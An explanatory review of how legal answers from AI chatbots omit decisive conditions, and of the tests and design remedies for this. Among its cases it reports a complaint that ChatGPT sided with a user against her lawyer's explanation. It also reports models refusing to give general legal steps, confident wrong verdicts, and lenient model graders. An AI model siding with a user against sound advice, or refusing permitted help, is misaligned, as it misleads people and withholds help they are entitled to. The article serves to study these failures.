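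The verification rules cover only what a filing contains, so a brief that cites real cases accurately but leaves out the exception that defeats its argument satisfies all of them. Lawyers' ethics rules address some omissions. They generally require a lawyer to disclose controlling authority directly against the client if the other side hasn't. But a lawyer who relied on an incomplete answer may not know that such authority exists, and someone who asked a chatbot about a deadline may never file anything for a court to check.

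### Nippon Life's case against OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on March 4, 2026, seeking to hold it responsible as the developer of a chatbot. According to Pierga's summary of the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and gave up any further claims about the dispute, and the court dismissed her case in a way that barred her from reopening it.

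Dela Torre later doubted the settlement, and her lawyer explained why she couldn't challenge it. Nippon alleges that she uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and that ChatGPT answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case with ChatGPT's help, filing 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements.

Nippon claims that ChatGPT practiced law without a license, induced Dela Torre to interfere with the settlement contract and helped her abuse the court process. Pierga argues that a person who gave Dela Torre the same individual advice would probably have been practicing law. It is unsettled whether that reasoning applies to software, because ChatGPT generates its replies from statistical patterns, even when they draw on the details of a user's case. Both Nippon's claims and Pierga's argument rest on the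 complaint, which gives only one side's account.

If the complaint is accurate, the decisive condition was in the conversation. The correspondence she uploaded included her lawyer's explanation, and ChatGPT sided with her against it. This resembles the experiment in which some models were far more likely to change their decision when a user argued back, but only the full conversation could show whether that happened here.

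The dispute became public because Dela Torre's filings cost Nippon money, which gave the company a reason to find out where they came from. When a chatbot's answer causes someone to miss a deadline, the opposing party usually benefits and has no reason to investigate.

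## How missing conditions and unstable answers are detected

To find a missing condition, a reader needs something to compare the answer with, such as an expert's list of conditions or the model's answer to a slightly different question. Researchers have built tests that use both kinds of comparison, and have also tried having other language models and people check answers.

### Scoring an answer against a checklist

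The most direct method is to write down what a complete answer must contain before looking at any answers. Take the woman in the first section, who lost a case against a private employer on March 2, 2026 and wants the judge to reconsider. An expert in appeals might list these conditions for her:

1. She has to file a notice of appeal with the clerk of the district court.
2. The notice is due 30 days after the clerk enters the judgment.
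3. The period is 60 days if the federal government is a party.
4. A timely motion to alter the judgment restarts the period.
5. That motion is due within 28 days of the judgment.
6. No judge can extend the 28 days.
7. A late motion may not restart the period.
8. She can file the notice of appeal while a timely motion is pending.
9. The court can extend the time to appeal only for excusable neglect or good cause.
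10. She has to request that extension within 30 days after the deadline.
11. The extension itself has a maximum length.
12. The court can reopen the time to appeal only for someone who did not receive proper notice of the judgment.

A grader marks each condition as stated correctly or not, which gives two scores:

coverage = conditions stated correctly / conditions on the list

completeness = 1 if the answer states every condition correctly, otherwise 0

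An answer that lacks only condition 6 has a coverage of 11/12, or 92%, but a completeness of 0. The woman would still accept the judge's invalid extension, file her motion too late and, in some courts, lose her appeal.

Average coverage can also rank a model that never gives a complete answer above one that usually does. Suppose a procedure has 12 conditions. Model A always leaves out condition 6 but states the rest, so its average coverage is 92%. Model B states all 12 conditions in 80 of 100 answers and only six in the other 20, so its average is 90%.

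Completeness can be too strict a test when the answer is for a single user. Condition 3 makes no difference to this woman, because her opponent is a private employer. The expert can mark the conditions that matter in her case and require the answer to include all of them. If an agency publishes one answer for everybody, that answer needs to include every condition.

In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose that such a list include "consequential" claims, meaning those where changing whether the claim is true would plausibly change what the user does. Deadlines and eligibility rules are examples. Their "claim recall" is the share of expected claims that the answer makes, which is close to coverage. They also give an answer no credit for how it handled the question if it presents an unsupported deadline as settled law, even if everything else in it is right.

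They also propose an error score that gives more weight to claims that could do more harm:

weighted error = weight of the answer's unsupported, overbroad or inapplicable claims / weight of all its claims

This score includes only claims the answer makes. The invented answer in the first section would probably score zero, because every sentence in it was true. Anyone who uses the weighted error therefore needs to report claim recall too.

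If a person sued over a debt does not respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a contest. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) turned California's rules for these judgments into a checklist of seven requirements, each with several parts. A case that failed any part failed the requirement. Law students applied the checklist to 188 cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had already granted judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount owed, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

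The court's attorneys also check these requirements, but they have about four minutes per case, while the students took 14. The extra time may explain much of what the students found.

Checklists don't remove disagreement either. On five of the seven requirements, the students agreed with each other 88% to 97% of the time. But most cases satisfy most requirements, so two careless reviewers would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was between 0.50 and 0.77, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Worledge and colleagues therefore collected three reviews of each case and used the majority view.

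The method takes a lot of expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that 250 legal questions would require 125 to 250 hours of work. A checklist also can't reveal a condition that its author forgot, although two experts who write their lists separately may each include some conditions the other missed.

### Changing one fact, or only the order

Paired tests need less expert work. The tester changes one decisive fact, which should change the model's answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz include such a pair about appeals. In both questions, the user lost a federal civil case, the clerk entered judgment on May 1, 2026, and the user asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The opponent is a private company in one question and the Department of Veterans Affairs in the other.

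A tester could extend the pair like this:

| Facts | Last day to appeal |
|---|---|
| The opponent is a private company | June 1, because day 30 is a Sunday |
| The opponent is the Department of Veterans Affairs | June 30 |
| Private company; user moved to alter the judgment on May 20 and the judge denied the motion on June 15 | July 15 |
| Private company; user made the same motion on June 1, after the 28 days, and the judge denied it on June 15 | June 1 |
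| Private company; user adds that it has 4,000 employees | June 1 |

The last version tests whether an irrelevant fact changes the answer. A model should get credit for a pair only if both answers are right. A model that always answers "30 days" is right about the private company and wrong about the department, so it scores 50% on individual questions but passes no pairs.

In a reordering test, the tester keeps every fact and changes only the sequence, and the conclusion should stay the same. For the deadline question, the user could name the opponent in the first sentence or the last. Excusable neglect needs more versions. Suppose the user misread the rule, filed four days late, caused the opponent no harm and acted honestly. These four facts have 24 possible orders, but four versions are enough to put each fact in each position once:

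| Version | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misread the rule | Four days late | No harm | Honest |
| 2 | Four days late | No harm | Honest | Misread the rule |
| 3 | No harm | Honest | Misread the rule | Four days late |
| 4 | Honest | Misread the rule | Four days late | No harm |

For each version, the tester asks whether a court is likely to grant an extension. If the model answers "no" only to version 2, it may be giving the reason for the delay more weight when it comes last. The tester should also run the four versions with one fact per message, since drift can develop over a conversation.

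A model that always answers "30 days" regardless of the facts passes every reordering test about deadlines, so these tests are useful only alongside tests in which the answer should change. The tester also has to run each version several times to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs.

Testing similar versions of a question can reveal errors that a single version misses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on tasks that are easy for people, using four similar versions of each task. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes on a task, it usually made them on only one of the four versions. On one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong or missing answers, against 11 for the other three combined, so a tester who used only one of the other three would have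 found few errors.

### Stress tests for legal answers

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a legal claim needs "warrant", meaning a source that exists, is in force, applies to the user's situation and supports the claim. They propose seven families of test questions whose answers can look well sourced but lack warrant. Four of these families are especially useful for finding missing conditions. The second example below adapts the late-motion case, and the others follow questions from Taranukhin and Shwartz's pilot study.

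| Family | Question | Failing answer | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in the same-sex marriage case? | Gives reasons for the dissent | Explains that she joined the majority |
| Omitted exception | Can the judge give me more time for a Rule 59(e) motion? (The model receives Rule 59 but not Rule 6.) | Yes, for good cause | No, or explains that another rule may forbid it |
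| Change in the law | Does the "undue burden" test from *Casey* still control abortion cases in 2026? | Yes | No, because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* |
| Missing jurisdiction | My heat is broken and the landlord won't fix it. How long do I have to file a claim? | 30 days | Explains the usual steps and asks where the user lives and when they gave notice |

Refusing to answer is also a failure. A reply such as "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" avoids giving a false deadline but withholds general steps that the model could safely explain.

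In the pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six questions: one that applied a default rule, one that refused and one that stated the necessary conditions. None of the 18 answers cited an invented source, so a check for fake citations would have passed them all. The default answer about a 30-day deadline cited the same real rule for the private company and the Department of Veterans Affairs, but it was right only for the company. The pilot shows that this kind of scoring can separate good answers from bad ones, but not how often models fail, because no model wrote the answers.

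John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, wrote 60 scenarios about Indian contract law to test chatbots. Ten concerned a change in the law on orders to carry out a contract, which courts could grant at their discretion until a 2018 amendment made them the normal remedy, with exceptions. ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) got seven of the ten right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Each chatbot scored between 80% and 100% on two groups of questions about settled contract law.

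The chatbots also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 19 of the 60 scenarios, Perplexity in nine and ChatGPT in four. Some of that confidence may come from the prompt, in which the researchers told each chatbot to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. That left little room to explain that courts had not settled how the amendment applies to older contracts.

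John and colleagues suggest that the many court decisions from before 2018 outweigh the newer statute in the models' training. Their test can't confirm this, because the ten scenarios also differed from the other 50 in subject. Researchers could instead give a model the same dispute twice, once under the old law and once under the new. If the model gave the old answer both times, the amendment would be the likely cause of the error.

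### Asking the same question again

Repetition requires no legal knowledge. The user asks the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and compares the answers. If the model gives a wrong date in one answer out of ten, at random, the chance of seeing at least one wrong date in n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 27% for three attempts, 65% for ten and 88% for 20. If the answers disagree, the user won't know which is right but will have a good reason to look up the rule.

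The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical wrong answers make the model look certain. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its mistakes in this way when researchers reran seven of the spacecraft scenarios.

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured both kinds of error. Their test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times. The five most consistent models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

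A single mistake can lower this score sharply. Suppose a model gets three versions right in all six runs and the fourth right in five. It has answered correctly 23 times out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs on the fourth version, and only five of them avoid the mistake. The model's score for the group is therefore 5/15, or 33%.

The published figures also show how much of each model's error repetition could reveal. The table gives the estimated results of asking each question four times:

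| Model | Right all four times | Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Wrong all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

Only the errors in the middle column would show up as disagreement between answers. Nearly all the failures of GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, are in the last column, and repetition wouldn't reveal them. If its errors had occurred at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of groups, since 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70. The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong.

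These percentages are weak evidence of how often models make legal errors, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. About 8% came from a more relevant mistake, in which the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it gives the usual answer of 30 days to someone who sued a federal agency.

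Stable errors also occur with legal material. *TriBench-Ko*, the test based on Korean court decisions, gave models some prompts five times. Two of the weakest models, Llama-3.1-8B and A.X-3.1-Light, were fairly consistent across the repetitions but mostly wrong.

If a model makes the same error every time, a tester who knows the right answer can catch it by asking the question once. Questions with known answers are worth saving and rerunning regularly, because a model's answers can change while its name stays the same.

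### Language models as graders

Expert grading is slow, so researchers often use one language model to grade another, but models are poor at detecting omissions. *TriBench-Ko* gave 13 models a legal text, such as a court decision, and a statement about it, and asked whether the statement was correct. For the omission items, the researchers removed legally essential material from otherwise correct statements. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the texts and the answer key.

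The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. An F1 score combines the share of a model's picks for a category that belong there with the share of all items in that category that the model finds. The researchers averaged the scores for the two categories, correct and incorrect statements. If half the statements are correct, guessing at random scores about 0.5 and accepting every statement scores 0.33.

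GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on invented content and 0.533 on omissions. The 13 models averaged 0.450 on omissions, and the highest score, 0.614, came from a Korean model that was weaker than GPT-5.4 overall. Omission scores were lowest, averaging 0.293, when the missing material was a relevant precedent from a list of cases. The researchers limited each answer to 64 tokens, which left the models little room to reason, and newer models with more room may do better.

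A checklist should make grading easier. The tester can ask 12 specific questions, such as whether the answer mentions that no judge can extend the 28-day limit, instead of asking whether anything is missing. But an experiment with a Polish exam showed that grading criteria don't guarantee accurate grading.

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership have to write a ruling in a practice case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam. The official examiners and GPT-4o both graded the rulings, and GPT-4o had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

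| Ruling written by | Examiners: total | GPT-4o: total | Examiners: use of legal provisions | GPT-4o: use of legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

GPT-4o passed three rulings that the examiners failed, and hardly distinguished the best from the worst. Its language marks for the two stronger models were close to the examiners', so most of the disagreement was about the law. The examiners found nonexistent provisions cited and real ones applied to the wrong point. They admitted that the rulings had at first looked legally valid to them too.

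The experiment covered three answers to one case, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Human marks are also imperfect. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders of computing work used the same marking guide but hardly agreed. It also cites British medical exams in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. But ordinary differences in strictness are unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points, or a mark of 28 out of 30 for legal provisions where the examiners gave zero.

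In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) got much better results with law exams from the University of Zurich. Legally trained researchers refined the grading prompt over several rounds. Three models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3) then graded each answer using reference answers written by professors, and the lowest score counted. This rule prevents a single lenient grader from raising the result, which is useful because GPT-4o was the most lenient of four models the researchers compared.

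Three legal experts graded 50 of the same answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and their grades differed by 1.95 points on average. The researchers compared each expert's grades, and those of the panel of models, with the average of the other two experts' grades. The panel came closer to that average than the three experts did on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, respectively.

Comparing a grader's marks with an average favors graders that avoid extreme marks, because their marks are rarely far from the average. The comparison also measures agreement about overall quality, which can hide an omission. An expert and a panel could both give nine out of ten to an answer that states 11 of 12 conditions, even if omitting the twelfth would cause someone to lose an appeal. To test whether a grader detects omissions, a researcher would need pairs of answers that are identical except for one missing condition,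 and would count how often the grader fails the incomplete answer.

### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes a text, its layers compute lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, to predict whether the text contains a particular fact. In principle, a probe could show that the model's activations contained information about a fact that its answer left out.

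Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tried this with 26 factors that matter in disputes over trade secrets, such as whether the owner took security measures. They worked in four steps:

1. A language model wrote thousands of short passages, most of which expressed a particular factor.
2. Two other models checked the labels. In a sample of 220, a human check agreed with 217.
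3. The researchers ran the passages through three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B) and recorded the activations.
4. They trained a probe for each factor on about half the passages and tested it on the rest.

The probes were nearly perfect for all 26 factors in all three models, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each passage was nearly perfect too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models represent the legal idea or just the wording that usually goes with it.

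In Qwen3-1.7B, the same internal feature was the best single predictor of two different factors: that a competitor could have discovered the secret by taking the product apart, and that the defendant actually did so. A feature that responds to any mention of taking products apart would do well on these passages, but it would not help much in a case that depends on whether the defendant really did it.

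Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the model's activations. Suppose a user mentions that the court's notice of the judgment took 25 days to arrive, which may allow the court to reopen the time to appeal. A probe might detect the late notice even though the model's answer never mentions reopening. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers would have to suppress the signal and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Ashley leave that experiment for later work.

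Probes also have practical limits. They require access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. The passages in this study were only two to four sentences long, whereas a real case file can contain many factors scattered over hundreds of pages.

### Whether people notice what is missing

Most studies of human readers measure whether they trust an answer, not whether they notice what it leaves out. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in the UK legal advice written by lawyers and by ChatGPT-4o, on subjects such as planning and traffic law. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they said they were more willing to act on the model's. A second experiment with 78 people had the same result. In a third, 110 people could tell the two apart more often than they would by chance.

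This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model's advice may have been clearer or more useful. To show overtrust, the researchers would have needed to vary whether the advice was correct. Lou and Shin expect overtrust to be worst when an answer confirms a user's mistaken belief about the law. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied Reddit users who had turned to AI for legal advice. To check the advice, a minority compared the answers of several models, and some posted it for other people to evaluate before acting on it. Other users relied on its lawyer-like form and reassuring tone.

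Comparing models is safer than asking one model twice, but different models can miss the same thing. In Kelly and colleagues' test, at least two models failed in 122 of the 136 groups. In 83 of those, a single version of the question accounted for at least half of the failures. If two models omit the ban on extending the 28 days, their agreement will make the user more confident in an incomplete answer.

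Seeing AI errors may lead people to check more often. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students, who rated how often they verified AI-generated citations. Students who had come across several invented cases averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. The effect could also run the other way, because students who check more citations will find more fakes.

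The second part of the Los Angeles study comes closest to a controlled test of finding legal gaps. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review debt cases with and without an AI assistant that checked each requirement and cited passages from the file. With the assistant, the students were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%.

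Unlike these students, someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has no list of requirements to check. The averages also combine cases where the assistant was right with cases where it was wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, does the most harm when the assistant is wrong and the reviewer would have been right alone. A tool can improve average accuracy while making reviewers less accurate in those cases.

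None of these studies removed a condition from legal advice and counted how many readers noticed. A researcher could do this by randomly giving each participant one of three answers to the late-motion question: a complete one, one without the ban on extending the 28 days, or one with an invented citation. Participants could look things up, then report any problems they found and the date they would file. The filing dates would matter more than the reported problems, because a participant may sense that something is missing and still choose a date that loses the appeal. Including both lawyers and people without legal training would show how much the results depend on knowing the rule beforehand.

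## Design remedies and how well they have worked

An expert's list of conditions can be used to grade answers. Software can also work through the list before the user sees anything, so that no condition on it is omitted. But these lists take expert time to write, and many developers first try rewording the prompt, which takes much less work.

### Better prompts

In the March 2026 tests of exception chains, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected seven qualified applicants under the invented spacecraft statute. Simpson and colleagues wrote a prompt aimed at this error. It included an instruction to evaluate each exemption independently and a warning about exception chains. These are the results for the 68 scenarios:

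| Prompt | Right answers | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61 (90%) | 7 | 0 |
| Improved | 44 (65%) | 4 | 20 |

With the new prompt, Opus approved people with 499 flight hours when they needed 500, people with expired medical certificates, and people on orbital missions who relied on the age exemption, which does not apply to those missions. GPT-5.4 made one mistake with the new prompt, after making none with the plain prompt.

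On this set of scenarios, the improved prompt prevents 3 wrongful refusals and causes 20 wrongful approvals. It reduces total harm only if a wrongful refusal is more than about 6.7 times (20/3) as bad as a wrongful approval. An agency might accept that ratio for some benefits. Someone asking whether they can still appeal probably wouldn't, because a wrongful "yes" can also lead them to lose the case.

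The result comes from one prompt and a version of Opus that soon changed. By April, Opus made only one mistake with the plain prompt, so the extra instruction had almost nothing to fix. Simpson and colleagues planned to test worked examples, self-criticism and a prompt that evaluates each route separately before combining them, but had not done so by July 2026.

Other prompts address silent failure by telling the model to abstain when it is unsure. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, asked models to name from memory the authorities that a US court had cited in an opinion. The best of 21 models scored below 7 out of 100. The researchers then told three open models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation, and to write that they couldn't verify it. The table shows how many of the low-scoring answers still named a specific authority:

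| Model | Original prompt | With the abstention instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |

Correct citations stayed near zero in all three. The instruction prevented some misleading answers, but the models gave so few correct ones that the test can't show how many correct answers the instruction would suppress. Some of the "misleading" authorities may also be real and relevant, since the answer key contains only what the court cited.

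*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate prompt on short factual questions, many of them obscure. The prompt told the model to state its confidence and follow five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. It also said that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If c is the chance of being right, answering scores c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 on average, which is more than 0.4 only when c is above 70%.

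These are the results for GPT-5 mini, converted to answers per 100 questions:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Plain instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| Full prompt with payoffs | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Software drops the answers with the lowest stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

The full prompt removed 32 wrong answers and 9 right ones. The plain instruction removed more wrong answers but also half the right ones, and it made another model, Llama 3 8B, decline almost every question. Sorting answers by stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt for GPT-5 mini but worse for the two other models.

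GPT-5 mini did not act as if it had calculated whether answering or declining would score more points. With the full prompt, it averaged about 0.34 points per question under the stated scoring rule, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by declining every question. Raising the stated penalty for an error from 1 to 100 barely changed the results, although at that penalty answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 99% confident. Changing the reward for declining had much more effect. Developers can therefore use stated rewards and penalties to make a model more cautious, but they have to find the right values by trial and error.

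These prompts add little to the cost of an answer, but they don't give the model a rule it lacks. A prompt that mentioned the ban on extending the 28-day limit might have saved the woman in the first section, but someone would have had to know that the ban mattered.

### Turning the law into a program

A rule engine makes that writing down systematic. The idea is much older than language models. Simpson and colleagues recount that Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and others translated the British Nationality Act 1981 by hand into Prolog, a logic-based programming language, and published the result in 1986.

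Their program treated anything it couldn't prove true as false, a convention called negation as failure. This is convenient for exceptions, which usually don't apply, but risky when a person supplies the facts. An appeals program built this way would assume that a user who mentioned no motion had filed none. A safer design has three values (true, false and unknown) and asks for an unknown fact only if it could change the outcome. An applicant with 1,000 flight hours passes that part of the spacecraft test at any age, so the program doesn't need to ask their age.

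Since 2020, government programs in New Zealand, France and Germany have encoded laws as decision trees, in an approach called Rules as Code. A tree with ten yes-or-no conditions can have up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) branches, whereas a logical formula can combine the same conditions in one line.

The system that Simpson and colleagues sell uses a language model for the drafting:

1. The model reads the statute and official guidance, and drafts each rule in a restricted formal language with a reference to the clause it came from.
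2. Experts write test cases, each with a set of facts and the expected result: eligible, ineligible or undetermined. The drafted rules have to pass these before anyone uses them.
3. A solver, which is a program for evaluating logical and numerical conditions, applies the rules to each person's facts.

The third step doesn't use the model, so updating the model can't change the result. If the formal rule for the spacecraft Act is right, the 59-year-old veteran with exactly 1,000 hours passes every time.

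Simpson and colleagues compared this system with three language models on 949 cases from nine *LegalBench* tasks. The cases were in ordinary prose, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 first extracted the facts for the engine. The engine got 900 right, or 94.8%. The tasks fall into two groups with very different results:

| System | Three tasks chosen by the authors (99 cases) | Six tasks chosen at random (850 cases) |
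|---|---|---|
| Rule engine, with Sonnet 4.6 extracting facts | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9% | 59.5% |

The first three tasks were chosen because each has a rule with several distinct parts, which suits an engine. The instructions for those tasks were also refined with knowledge of the test cases. On the six randomly chosen tasks, the engine's lead over the two Claude models is small enough to be due to chance. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is large, but comes mainly from the prompt format that made GPT-5.4 answer "yes" to nearly everything on some tasks. Removing the sample questions from one of those prompts cut the engine's lead on that task from 44 points to about 5.

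Simpson and colleagues also added guidance based on legal practice to some of the rule sets, while the models working alone used *LegalBench*'s standard prompts. Part of the engine's lead may come from that guidance rather than the solver. The results support using an engine for rules with several conditions, but give little reason to use one for sorting contract clauses.

### What a rule engine can guarantee

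The guarantee covers only the third step, in which the engine correctly applies a formal rule to a set of facts. The answer can still be wrong if the drafting model never received part of the law, the formal rule doesn't match the law, or the facts are wrong.

If the model drafted the appeal rules from Civil Rule 59 and Appellate Rule 4 but left out Civil Rule 6, which bans the judge's extension, the engine would accept that extension for the woman in the first section and for everyone else in her position. A language model answering directly might mention the ban in some conversations, but the engine would omit it every time until its rules were corrected. One correction would fix the error for everybody.

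In the vendor's own test, the engine agreed with the answer key on all 225 scenarios. It was bound to, because the formal rules it ran also determined the right answers. The result shows that the solver works, but the test did not check whether the rules match the law.

Test cases are the main protection against a badly drafted rule. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a system by other researchers that checks drafted rules before use. It looks first for errors of form, then for rules that contradict each other, have no effect or apply too broadly. Finally, it runs known cases to see whether they trigger the expected provisions. A rule set that omits the ban on extensions could easily pass the first two checks. Only a known case that depends on the ban would expose the omission, so somebody again has to think of including such a case.

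The other weak point is extracting the facts. If the woman writes that the judge gave her until April 17, a model might record the extension but not which deadline it was for. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system for Chinese criminal law in which two agents with different roles extract the facts separately before a solver applies the statute. In a drug case, where the amount sold determines the sentencing range, a person can look at the evidence if the agents disagree about the amount. The solver still won't receive a fact that both agents overlook.

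Simpson and colleagues estimate that asking GPT-5.4 costs about two cents per scenario, while the engine costs almost nothing to run once the rules exist. The expensive part is having experts write test cases, which has to continue as the law changes. That expense is easier to justify for an agency that decides thousands of similar claims than for a lawyer with an unusual one.

Engines suit fixed conditions better than multi-factor tests. Automating "excusable neglect" would mean replacing the judge's weighing of four factors with a formula, such as excusing any delay of up to 14 days that harmed nobody. The creditors in *Pioneer*, who were 20 days late and won, would have lost under that formula. An engine can still handle the fixed conditions around the test, such as the last day to ask for an extension and the longest extension the court may give, while a person weighs the four factors.

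### A second model's opinion

When nobody has written formal rules, a second model can check the first. Demir tried this with the CaseHOLD questions, where a model has to pick the holding a court gave or answer that none of the listed ones is right. The second model was a decision model, which returns a probability for each option. Demir tested three ways of combining them. One is meant to save money: the decision model answers alone when it is confident, and the system calls the other model only for the remaining questions. The other two check the first model's answer:

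- **Veto:** the system accepts the first model's answer unless the second gives "none of these" a probability above a set threshold.
- **Agreement:** the system accepts an answer only if both models choose it, and sends everything else to a person.

Without a check, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions. Requiring it to agree with pplx-decider, a cheap decision model, lowered this to 9.4% and raised the cost by about 1%. It also took more human time, because needless reviews, in which a person has to look even though the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

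Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. Demir scores each system by

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

where k is the harm of a wrong citation, counted in reviews. Per 1,000 questions, with k = 5, Gemini alone costs 5 × 184 + 30 = 950, and the agreement rule costs 5 × 94 + 127 = 597. The rule prevents 90 wrong citations and adds 97 reviews, so it pays for itself whenever k is above 97/90, or about 1.1. Demir knows of no estimate of k for legal research, but a citation that could lead to sanctions is surely worth more than 1.1 look-ups.

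The calculation makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. Demir removed the right holding from 31% of the questions, and if it is missing less often in practice, the rule will prevent fewer errors and send more good answers for review. The formula also leaves out reviews in which a person confirms that no listed holding is right, which are useful but which a firm still has to staff.

In about half of the questions where Gemini chose a wrong holding, pplx-decider chose the same one, and their agreement would have made the wrong answer look more reliable. Lowering the veto threshold catches more of these errors but also sends more questions to a person. At k = 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent over half of the questions for review and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

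Some firms can't send client documents to an outside service. For them, Demir trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 10,000 questions to imitate the probabilities of Jev, another decision model. Training took about 90 minutes on one workstation. When no holding was right, the copy still chose one in 31.2% of questions, close to Jev's 30.1%. Like Jev, it also abstained too often.

These checks address wrong authorities and unjustified confidence. They do much less about false completeness, since both models consider only the options presented to them, and language models are poor at detecting what a text leaves out. The agreement rule might work better if each model had to answer a specific question, such as whether the draft mentions the limit on extensions, but Demir's experiment doesn't test this.

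### Interviews that ask for every fact

Many errors begin with a fact that the user never mentioned. A guided interview prevents this by asking a fixed set of questions, with each answer determining what comes next. For a federal civil appeal, it might begin like this:

1. On what date did the clerk enter the judgment?
2. Is the United States, a federal agency or a federal officer a party?
3. Has anyone asked the judge to change the judgment or hold a new trial? If so, when?
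4. Has the judge extended any deadline? Which one?

The fourth answer would have revealed that the extension described in the first section was worthless. The interview includes these questions every time, whereas a chatbot might not ask them. But the interview will still omit any question its author forgot to include, such as one about extensions.

Interviews are expensive to build, and language models can help. *Weaving Pathways for Justice with GPT* (2023) found that models could draft interviews for the simplest forms with almost no human help, especially forms with little conditional logic, but complex ones still needed human review and editing. Newer models may need less help with complex forms, but legal procedures with many exceptions are among the difficult cases.

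A simpler design skips the interview and gives the model the written rules. *Getting in the Door* (2024), a study of how accurately language models apply the rules that legal aid organizations use to screen applicants, argues that this design would be easier and faster to deploy than formal models of eligibility. The model must then identify the missing facts itself, and the tests with simulated legal clients showed that models often fail to ask what a lawyer would.

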